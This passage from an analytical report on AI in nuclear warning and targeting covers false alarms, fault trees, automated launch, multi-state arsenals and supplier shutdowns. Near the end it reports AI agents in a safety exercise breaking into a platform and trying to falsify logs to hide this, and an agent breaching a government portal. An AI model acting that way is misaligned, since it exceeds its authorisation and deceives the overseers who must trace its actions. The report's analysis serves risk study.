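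Officials disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike on the Iranian school. Those involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to spot outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that nothing suggests Maven malfunctioned or chose the school on its own. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people working from old information. The officials also blamed the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which shortened the checks, and cuts to the teams that assess the risk to civilians, none of whose members reviewed the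 site.

These accounts rest largely on anonymous sources, and most of the people involved have interests to protect. The Pentagon has not released its findings. In July The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported, citing CNN, that the military had delayed its own intelligence review. According to ProPublica, President Trump at first blamed Iran without offering evidence.

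We therefore cannot say that the school would have survived without Maven. A planner with a paper file would have read the same wrong entry, and might have approved it too. But a slower process would have given staff more chances to order a new photograph or ask a civilian-harm specialist. The most useful detail is that staff relied on the software for a check its maker had not built into it, much like the students who missed events because the aid gave no alert. After the strike, Palantir added tools that re-examine the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies, so the check staff had counted on was technically feasible but missing at the time of the strike.

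The number of strikes also limits what human approval can achieve. If 99.9 percent of the entries behind 13,000 strikes were correct, 13 strikes would still hit the wrong thing. Recognition software adds errors. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. Maven has probably improved since then.

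Nuclear warning differs from this in ways that could make mistakes both less and more likely. A whole chain of officers would concentrate on one alarm, so nobody would wave it through as one item among a thousand. But they would have far less time than the staff at Central Command, who had days or weeks to prepare their targets and still missed a school that was visible in commercial satellite images. Humans approved every strike, so the war met Bessent's later standard of human involvement.

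### Automated launch as a commitment

These concerns assume that governments want people to decide but may fail to keep them in control. A government might also give up human control on purpose. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz argue that automated launch could make nuclear threats more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz start from a weakness in nuclear threats. Using a nuclear weapon against a state that can retaliate would be close to suicidal, so a threat to do it over anything less than national survival sounds like a bluff. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel wins, because the other has to swerve. Delegating a launch to a lower-ranking officer or making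 a public threat partly commits a leader in this way, but a person must still choose to fire. A computer doesn't weigh the cost unless programmed to. Perimeter was built to guarantee retaliation and left its human crew a choice, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz consider a system that could support aggression.

They tested the idea on British respondents with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Some respondents read that Putin would decide whether to launch, while others read that Russian AI would launch automatically when early-warning systems detected NATO's move. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. The second survey left out a sentence saying that a computer, not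 Putin, would make the final decision. In the third survey, each member of parliament (MP) read both versions.

| Effect of automated launch, compared with Putin deciding | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference; about 39% in both cases |
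| Support for defying the threat | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 11% | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The MPs' answers are the most relevant and the hardest to interpret. They were less willing to defy a machine than a human, but did not think the machine more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or that they expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down. The nine-point difference among 117 MPs amounts to about ten people, so the result needs repeating before anyone bases a forecast on it.

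Much of the effect may also come from mentioning nuclear weapons explicitly. The preprint *Out of the Loop* (2025) compares both explicit threats with a vague one that didn't mention them. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34 percent after the vague threat and about 39 percent after either explicit one. For this audience, a leader could get nearly all of the extra credibility by naming the weapon, without automating anything.

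Real targets would also doubt that the system was on. In the surveys, intelligence agencies had confirmed that it was, but a real leader could announce an automated system and secretly keep an off switch. If a target government thought there was a 30 percent chance that the machine was in charge, the 12-point gain among citizens would shrink to less than 4. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that any chance above zero adds some pressure, and that a demonstration could raise that chance. That is fair, but so small a gain may not be worth the reaction the announcement provokes.

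The risk of false alarms is the strongest reason not to adopt such a system. If Russia connected a detector with 1 false alarm in 10,000 hours to an automatic launch and left it on for a 30-day crisis, the chance of an accidental nuclear strike would be about 7 percent. The real figure would probably be higher, because the trigger in the scenario is a conventional missile or aircraft near Estonia, which is much easier to misidentify than a mass missile attack. A leader could keep an override to avoid this risk, but being able to back down would weaken the commitment that automation is meant to create. If both sides automated without an override, neither could back down.

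Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch, and they concede that the MPs' answers on credibility suggest limited incentives to build it. Their article for policymakers, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), cites Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who want an American system to deter an attack on Washington. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching weapons distracts from more realistic threats. On present evidence it is right about which threats are more likely, since every other route in this section already exists in some form and automated launch for coercion does not.

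Coercive automation would, however, be unusually easy to observe, because a launch system meant to frighten an opponent works only if the opponent hears about it. A neural network in a warning centre, by contrast, can stay secret for decades. A forecaster can therefore ask whether any nuclear-armed state will publicly claim by 2030 to have a system that can launch without a human decision. Given the incentive that Schwartz and Horowitz describe, the probability should be higher for Russia than for the four powers that have promised human control, but still only a few percent.

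## Estimating the risk of accidents in a complex system

Even a government that keeps people in charge of every launch could start a nuclear war by mistake if its leaders believed a false warning and fired what they took to be a counterattack. Specialists call this inadvertent nuclear war. It has never happened, so forecasters have to estimate the risk from false alarms that people caught and from the number of years without a nuclear attack.

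### Four false alarms

During the Cold War, American officers assessed a possible attack in up to three conferences. A missile display conference connected the duty officers at the main command posts, a threat assessment conference added senior commanders, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counted 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America and four threat assessment conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, but no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

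On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Software that simulated a Soviet attack had got into the live warning system during a test. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, without the president. Satellites and radars showed no launches, and after eight minutes NORAD was confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. According to a headline from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, NORAD concluded after the same eight minutes that an attack was under way, which fits the outcome less well. Nobody fully established the cause. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the precise failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer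 or both had been at fault.

A faulty computer chip caused three more false alarms between 28 May and 6 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. On 3 June the bomber force's headquarters saw 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020, and its crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Officers soon doubted the warning because the direct feeds from the satellites and radars showed nothing and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Engineers installed a software fix, but the fault recurred on 6 June. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the situation was "very serious".

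Even the most famous story from these months has an uncertain date. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a 3 a.m. call reporting 2,200 incoming missiles and was a minute from calling the president when another call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it in June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits June, when the chip was producing 2s, but Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits November.

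Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet bunker received satellite warnings that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The commander, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds over a missile field in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. This reconstruction fits the apparent Soviet decision a year later to watch the field from a second angle.

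On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Its flight resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the notice never reached the warning crew, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former Russian diplomat who said the alarm activated even President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, and a former CIA official who called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, rates the danger three out of ten and suspects that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin a day later, according to the BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026).

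The American record is fairly reliable for 1977 to 1983 but sparse afterwards, because NORAD stopped releasing its false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s. The Soviet government kept the 1983 incident secret until the early 1990s. A count of publicly known false alarms is therefore a minimum. Sources disagree even about the better-documented years. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, lists the events of 6 June 1980 as a fifth threat assessment conference, but Brown's memo mentions only a display conference that day.

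### What 81 quiet years can show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, about 81 years ago. The simplest base rate is zero events in 81 years, or 0 percent, but few people would bet on that. Statisticians get a more sensible answer by adding imaginary years to the record to represent what they believed beforehand. With *a* imaginary years that include a nuclear attack and *b* that do not, the estimate is:

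annual probability = a / (a + b + 81)

| Belief before seeing the record | a | b | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior, a standard choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.6% |
| Uniform prior, another standard choice | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.2% |
| Pessimist | 1 | 9 | 10% | 1.1% |
| Optimist | 1 | 999 | 0.1% | 0.09% |

The two standard choices of prior give estimates that differ by a factor of two, although they use the same history. Someone who began with an estimate of 10 percent a year would have to revise it a great deal, because 81 quiet years are strong evidence against a risk that high. Someone who began with 0.1 percent would hardly revise it, because the record is almost no evidence against that figure. The chance of 81 quiet years is 44 percent if the annual risk is 1 percent and 92 percent if it is 0.1 percent, so the record favours the lower figure by only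 about two to one.

An upper bound can be calculated without a prior. The method that gave an upper bound of 3.8 percent a year for war between nuclear-armed states gives 3.6 percent for any nuclear attack, since at that rate there would be a one in twenty chance of going 81 years without one.

These figures cover every kind of nuclear use, including deliberate attacks, so they overstate the risk from false alarms alone. They also depend on starting the count just after Nagasaki. With the uniform prior, counting 1945 as a year with an attack would double the estimate to 2.4 percent. Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, adds that survivors of a dangerous period can mistake luck for safety, like the winners of a coin-flipping contest. The record also provides almost no evidence about machine learning in warning systems, since nearly all of it predates the technology.

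### Estimates from near misses

Near misses are more common than nuclear wars, so they seem to offer better statistics. One method estimates the risk of nuclear war by multiplying how often near misses occur by the chance that one ends in war. Martin Hellman, an engineer who applies risk analysis to deterrence, counted one crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis in 50 years, a rate of 2 percent a year.

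Estimates of the other factor, the chance that a crisis leads to war, vary widely. President Kennedy put the chance of war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy later put it at no more than one in 100 (Scouras 2019, *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*). Multiplying these by Hellman's 2 percent gives an annual risk of 0.7 to 1 percent using Kennedy's estimate and at most 0.02 percent using Bundy's. Scouras thinks the evidence could support either estimate, depending on how one interprets incidents such as the forced surfacing of a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo.

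Counting more near misses barely changes the estimated risk of a launch. Suppose there were n serious false alarms in 81 years and none led to a launch. They occurred at a rate of n/81 a year, and with a uniform prior, the chance that the next one leads to a launch is 1/(n + 2). Multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.9 percent a year for five alarms and 1.2 percent for fifty. The estimates are close because each alarm is evidence of danger but also evidence that people catch mistakes. How each alarm ended is more informative, especially how many separate checks would have had to fail for it to lead to a launch.

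### A small fault tree

A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. If several events must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them would be enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when all the events are rare. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) builds such a tree for the United States and Russia. It distinguishes calm periods from crises because warning officers demand less evidence in a crisis. A warning from one sensor may then be enough to convince them, and they may even treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

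The table is a much smaller version. The alarm rates come from American data for 1977 to 1983, doubled on the assumption that the Soviet system behaved the same way. Crises occur at Hellman's rate and last three weeks. The percentages in the middle columns are invented.

| Path to a mistaken launch | Alarms a year | Reach the leader as a likely attack | Leader launches | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
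| Calm, alarm that reaches senior officers | 1.7 | 2% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Crisis, alarm that reaches senior officers | 0.002 | 50% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Crisis, one sensor's warning that nobody explains in time | 0.34 | 5% | 10% | 0.17% |
| Total | | | | 0.21% |

Crises take up about 0.1 percent of the time in this example but account for most of the risk. Most of the crisis risk comes from the lower standard of evidence, under which routine sensor warnings are treated as possible attacks.

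Barrett and colleagues gave their uncertain inputs ranges instead of single values and ran the tree 10,000 times. The median was 0.9 percent a year and the mean 2 percent, with 90 percent of results between 0.02 and 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3 percent and the range was 0.001 to 5 percent. The top of that second range is several thousand times the bottom, which makes it a poor forecast. They acknowledge this by putting more weight on ranges and trends than on particular values.

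The tree is more useful for comparing policies, because many of its uncertain inputs affect both sides of the comparison. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time, the median would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent. If both took their forces off high alert half the time, without the other side being able to tell when, it would fall to 0.5 percent.

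### Adding a fusion model

Suppose that two sensors each raise a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 hours. If their errors are independent, they both raise one in the same hour about once every 11,000 years, or 100 million hours. Suppose instead that one AI model processes both feeds, and in 1 of every 100,000 hours it makes an error that causes a false attack to appear in both. Joint false alarms then occur about once every 11 years, a thousand times as often. Even though the model makes such errors a tenth as often as either sensor raises a false alarm, it removes nearly all the protection that the second sensor provided.

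Real warning systems never had the protection that independent sensors would provide. At the rates above, independent failures should have produced no joint false alarms in the United States between 1977 and 1983, yet six alarms reached the threat assessment stage. The four that Hart and Goldwater describe came from an old rocket body detected by one radar, the test data, a Soviet training launch whose path looked threatening, and the chip. None of these involved two sensors failing separately.

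If both countries installed such a model, it would add about 0.18 joint false alarms a year. That is only a tenth more alarms, but officers would find them unusually convincing. If half of them reached the leader as a likely attack, and 1 percent of those led to a launch, they would add 0.09 percentage points to the annual risk of a launch in calm periods alone. The model might also help officers explain ambiguous warnings faster. If it halved the share they failed to explain in time during a crisis, it would remove 0.08 points, and the total risk would stay at about 0.22 percent.

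Whether the model helps or harms therefore depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If its shared errors became a hundred times as frequent in a crisis, when the data looked unfamiliar, the total would rise to 0.32 percent. The system would be safer if officers kept direct access to each sensor's data, which was how they recognised the false alarms of June 1980. A fusion model that replaced this access with one combined assessment would remove that check.

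### Are such accidents inevitable?

A fault tree contains only the paths that its builders thought of. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems the worst paths are the ones nobody can list in advance. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways that operators don't expect and often can't see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow concluded that such systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them, and that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions.

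Nuclear warning fits the description. GAO reported that by 1981 NORAD's system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. Launch on warning leaves only minutes to correct a mistake. The June 1980 alarms also support Perrow's point about safety devices, because the messages that carried the false 2s existed only to check that the lines were working.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested this theory on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared it with the view that organisations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if their leaders put safety first, build in redundancy, train constantly and learn from mistakes. Sagan found a long series of near-accidents in the nuclear arsenal, which had looked like a good case for that view because there had been no accidental war. On 28 October 1962, as the Cuban missile crisis was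 ending, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape that simulated a missile from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. In 1979, test data again entered the live warning system.

According to the National Security Archive, Sagan argued that officers might have gone much further during the alarms of 1979 and 1980 if Soviet missile tests had occurred at the same time or if relations with Moscow had been worse. He thought officials preferred blaming a 46-cent chip or a person with the wrong tape to questioning the system's design.

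Hart and Goldwater took the opposing view, writing that "in a real sense the total system worked properly" because people correctly judged the false data and prevented any irreversible step. The military then addressed the causes. It built a separate test facility for $16 million, gave NORAD a display of what it was sending to others, and changed the line-check messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings. Duty officers at bomber headquarters had previously alerted crews at any sign of attack, but under most conditions they now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds first.

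The years without an accidental war can't settle this dispute, because Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents should happen. A more informative test is whether the same kind of failure returns after a repair. The fix of June 1980 failed within three days, and test data on live systems caused trouble in both 1962 and 1979. The later changes seem from the public record to have held, although Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without leading to alerts.

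The argument that redundancy and practice can prevent accidents is a good one for the existing system, whose operators have seen thousands of false signals and know what they look like. It is weaker for software that developers retrain every few months, because each new version may make different mistakes, and the operators' experience with the old one may mislead them.

### Looking for unsafe interactions

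Traditional hazard analysis examines each part of a system to find how it could fail and what would follow. It would have covered the faulty chip that caused the 1980 false alarm, but it could easily have missed the other three alarms, which came from the way working parts interacted. In 1979 nobody could identify a broken part, in 1983 the satellite detected real infrared light, and in 1995 the radar tracked a real rocket.

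Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis for finding such problems. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, such as a launch against a country that has not attacked. They then map who controls what, including the information that each person or program relies on. For every instruction or report in the map, they ask how it could be dangerous if it were missing, came when it should not, came too early, too late or in the wrong order, stopped too soon, or lasted too long. Finally, they look for what could cause each dangerous case.

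Applied to a fusion model that reports an attack to duty officers, these questions turn up several hazards in which nothing breaks:

- The model discards a real missile track because it resembles the clutter in its training data.
- It reports high confidence before the radars could have seen anything, so officers wrongly assume that two kinds of sensor agree.
- It keeps an alert on the screen after the sensors have cleared, and a commander joining the conference late takes it for a new attack.

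Each suggests a requirement that engineers can check. For example, the model might be required to display which sensors contributed to an assessment and when. The method doesn't give probabilities, so it can't replace a fault tree, but it can identify branches missing from one.

### A proposed framework for AI

The United States has no agreed procedure of this kind for AI in NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes one. Strategic Command would write it with two Pentagon policy offices, the defence research agency DARPA and the agency that maintains the warheads. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office would then apply it with Strategic Command. AI used for warning and decision support would face stricter oversight than, for example, AI used to model how warheads age.

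Under the framework, evaluators would test for three hazards. They would measure how often a model produces confident falsehoods, using data from its intended job, some of it highly classified. They would study whether operators rely on the model too much, including when tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also stage attacks on the model and its operators, for example by poisoning training data or hiding instructions in the text the model reads. The proposal goes beyond existing American policy, which Congress set out in a defence law for 2025. That policy says AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action, but it leaves open how people reach the decision.

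The tests of tired operators would be especially valuable, since almost nothing is known about automation bias in warning crews. But the proposal's three hazards each concern a single AI system, and none covers the loss of independence when two sensors share a model. The proposal also sets no pass mark, so officials could complete every test and still have no rule for rejecting a system. Strategic Command would also help judge software that it wants to use. Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the job of assessing an attack from that of responding to it, and there is a similar case for giving the final say on new warning software to people who won't operate it.

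### What testing can show

Testing can measure a system's false alarm rate in peacetime. If the system runs for n hours without a false alarm, the upper limit on its hourly rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/n. Showing that a model produces fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 hours would therefore take 300,000 hours without one, or about 34 years. Engineers can shorten this by replaying recorded data, but NORAD's archive covers only the conditions its sensors have recorded. They would also have to repeat the test after any update that could change the model's errors.

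Missed attacks are harder to test for, because there are no real attacks to test on. Engineers can use test launches to check whether a model recognises the heat and path of a single missile, but they have to rely on simulations for a large attack. If a model detects all of 300 simulated attacks, its miss rate is probably below 1 percent for attacks like those. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that a real enemy does something the simulations left out and the model misses the attack as a result. The overall chance of a miss could then be about 11 percent, and it would still be about 10 percent if the model detected all of 30,000 simulated attacks.

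The controllers had dealt well with false data, but Senators Hart and Goldwater wondered whether they could have handled a real attack that came just after it. Few tests would cover this situation. Brown likewise told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause officers to ignore a real one. An exercise could test this by giving a crew several false warnings and then a simulated attack, with the AI model wrong in some of these cases.

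The safest way to gain experience with a new model is to run it alongside the existing system for several years, with no influence on decisions, and to investigate every disagreement between the two. This would reveal many peacetime errors and let operators learn how the model fails, but it would provide little evidence about the model's performance in a crisis unless one happened during the trial.

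## Accounting for more states, companies and other actors

Barrett and colleagues' fault tree covers only the United States and Russia, and most of the theory of stability also assumes two rivals. Nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs (9 × 8 / 2) and 84 groups of three (9 × 8 × 7 / 6). Most of these hardly matter. Britain and France, for example, are not going to fight each other. Seven pairs probably account for most nuclear planning: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea; Russia with Britain and France; and India with China and Pakistan. Those seven connect every nuclear-armed state except Israel in one network. In eight of the 84 groups of three, one state faces two opponents, so the two-player theory does not hold.

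### Three large arsenals

If three states each want at least as many warheads as their two rivals combined, no two of them can achieve this at the same time unless the third has none. Suppose they have a, b and c warheads. If a is at least b + c, and b is at least a + c, then a is at least a + 2c, which is possible only if c is zero.

The Pentagon expects China to reach 1,000 warheads. Russia has 1,796 deployed, so the United States would then need about 2,800 if it wanted to match the two combined. That would be 1.6 times Russia's force and 2.8 times China's. If Russia caught up, the United States would need 3,800 to match both again, and each further round would add another thousand.

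Planning by targets causes the same problem. American planners might add 640 warheads, two for each of China's new silos, with only China in mind. But crews can retarget a submarine's missiles, so Russia has to assume the new warheads could hit its own silos, and China has to assume the same about warheads meant for Russia. A force sized against two opponents can therefore look like a first-strike force to each of them. Missile defences have the same effect, because an interceptor bought to stop a North Korean missile could also stop a Chinese one.

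A third state also complicates warning. American silo missiles fired at China or North Korea would fly over Russia, so a war that did not involve Russia could set off its warning system even if the software worked correctly. Officers would have to work out who had fired, since a missile rising from the Pacific might be Russian, Chinese or North Korean. Software trained to tell them apart would have few examples to learn from. According to Perry World House, China's missile test in July 2026 was only its third in the Pacific, after one in the 1980s and one in 2024.

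Calling China a peer is generous, because its 620 warheads are about an eighth of the American total. That gap gives Beijing less reason to accept limits, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) points out. Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the United States, Russia and China are all upgrading their arsenals to close gaps they perceive in their own deterrence. They cannot all succeed if each tries to match the other two combined.

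### China, India and Pakistan

China plans its nuclear forces in response to the United States, India responds to China, and Pakistan responds to India. An American programme for finding mobile launchers could therefore, in principle, lead Pakistan to build more warheads, even if American planners never considered Pakistan.

Past stockpile estimates suggest that this effect is weak. In January 2020 the Stockholm institute's estimates were 320 warheads for China, 150 for India and 160 for Pakistan. By January 2026 China's stockpile had grown by 94 percent, India's by 27 percent and Pakistan's by 6 percent. If India responds to China, and Pakistan to India, in those proportions, a Chinese increase from 620 to 1,000 would add about 33 Indian warheads and 7 Pakistani ones. This may overstate the link, because each country also has its own reasons to build.

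A crisis could spread along the chain much faster. In May 2025 a conflict between India and Pakistan escalated within days to Indian air strikes deep inside Pakistan. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) reports that after strikes on 10 May, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread online, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. In July, Rahul Singh, the Indian army's deputy chief, said China had passed Pakistan live information about Indian deployments, which Pakistan denied. If he was right, a third nuclear-armed state was already helping one side find the other's forces.

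An Indian officer also acknowledged using an AI targeting system, with a claimed accuracy of 94 percent. Nazir and Imtiaz calculate that this means one potentially wrong strike in seventeen, but that holds only if nobody checks the system's output. The more important unknown is how often an error would lead to a strike on a weapon that can carry nuclear warheads. Nazir and Imtiaz also write that the two countries have no crisis hotline "worthy of the name", which is too harsh, since senior officers on the two sides arranged the ceasefire of 10 May by telephone.

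Their best proposal is "default-to-delay", under which unexpected data would slow a command system down instead of speeding up its alerts. India and Pakistan would give up little by adopting it, because missiles between them arrive within minutes and neither can rely on launch on warning. The United States or Russia would give up much more.

### Companies that can limit a service

Planners now need to consider what companies might do in a crisis, because a company that rents out satellite links, cloud computing or access to an AI model can change the service during a war. Planners could ignore this when companies sold equipment, such as radars, that the seller couldn't switch off.

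SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, provides the best-documented cases. Mint's *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*, a Reuters investigation, reports that Musk told an engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage around Kherson while Ukrainian troops were advancing there. At least a hundred terminals went dark and an encirclement failed. Three people familiar with the order believed that he feared Russian nuclear retaliation. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate but did not say which parts. If the account is right, one businessman changed the course of a battle because of his own estimate of nuclear risk.

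On 14 October 2026 Starshield, the military version of the service, stopped working for Ukrainian drones flying faster than 160 kilometres an hour. SpaceX lifted some limits later that month, but the speed limit returned over Russian-occupied territory in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*. The effect is disputed. Ukraine's interception rate for jet-powered drones fell only from 77 to about 74 percent during the October limits. However, UNN's *SpaceX denied changes following reports of a new Starshield outage for Ukraine* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian official who said every mission was failing by the third day of the November limits.

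Nobody could establish who had made the decision. Cybernews' *Here’s how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine’s defenses* (2026) reports that Musk said in October he had ordered the restriction. On 12 November SpaceX said nothing had changed, and on 18 November Musk said he had no control over Starshield. An American government source told Hindustan Times that the October decision bypassed the Pentagon, which got the service partly restored only by sending SpaceX a notice of non-compliance. An adversary trying to work out whether a similar outage was American policy would have had no better information than the Ukrainians.

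Cloud suppliers can act in the same way. In September 2025 Microsoft said it had disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on its servers.

The dispute over AI models has been about Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February and March 2026 the government declared the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record justifying its actions "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation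 by two votes to one, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wants the full court to rehear the case, but the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

Part of that quarrel concerned missile attack. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration say Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with the company's view say Anthropic had made an offer on missile defence. The Philadelphia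 Inquirer (2026) gives a different date and describes an intercontinental missile, so the details are uncertain. SecurityWeek reports that Michael later spoke of having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. That is too little time to settle a contract dispute, so a government needs to know beforehand what its supplier will allow.

The appeals court's reasoning applies to almost any supplier of AI models. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates. A military could run a frozen copy on its own computers, but it would then have to do without updates or test each one.

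A forecaster should ask the following about each supplier:

- Can it stop or change the service without the customer's consent, and has it done so before?
- Which military functions would fail, and how long would a replacement take?
- Could officers tell within minutes that the supplier had caused the failure, and not an enemy?
- Does a rival regard the company as an arm of the state, and therefore as a target?

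Past behaviour gives a rough base rate for the first of these. SpaceX reportedly limited Ukraine's military use of Starlink near Kherson and around Crimea in 2022, and again in October and November 2026. That is four limits in under five years, or about a 7 percent chance in any given month. The chance is probably higher in a crisis, because the limits came when Ukrainian operations were succeeding.

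In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang calls for research on how technology companies and satellite constellations like Starlink shift the balance of power, and on how weaknesses in private networks could spread to nuclear facilities. Perry World House sees an advantage in private involvement because the standards and tests for commercial software are partly public, so negotiators can refer to them more easily than to classified programmes.

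### Blaming the wrong state

A terrorist group, a smaller state or a malfunctioning AI agent might interfere with a nuclear network, and the victim might blame its main rival. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps without waiting for instructions. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models during a safety exercise. The agents tried to falsify logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither system had anything to do with nuclear weapons, but false logs in a nuclear network could mislead an investigator who had to name an attacker quickly.

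The example below uses invented figures. A state in a crisis finds an intruder in its warning network, and the technical traces point to its rival.

| Who did it | Probability before seeing the traces | Chance of such traces | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival, on orders | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| The rival's AI agent, without orders | 10% | 80% | 16% |
| A third party | 30% | 40% | 24% |

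The traces have not changed the probability of a deliberate attack, because a third party can forge them and a rival acting on orders would often hide them. If forgery were so hard that a third party had only a 2 percent chance of leaving such traces, they would raise the probability to 78 percent. Investigators who wrongly treat traces as forgery-proof will be far too confident that an attack was deliberate.

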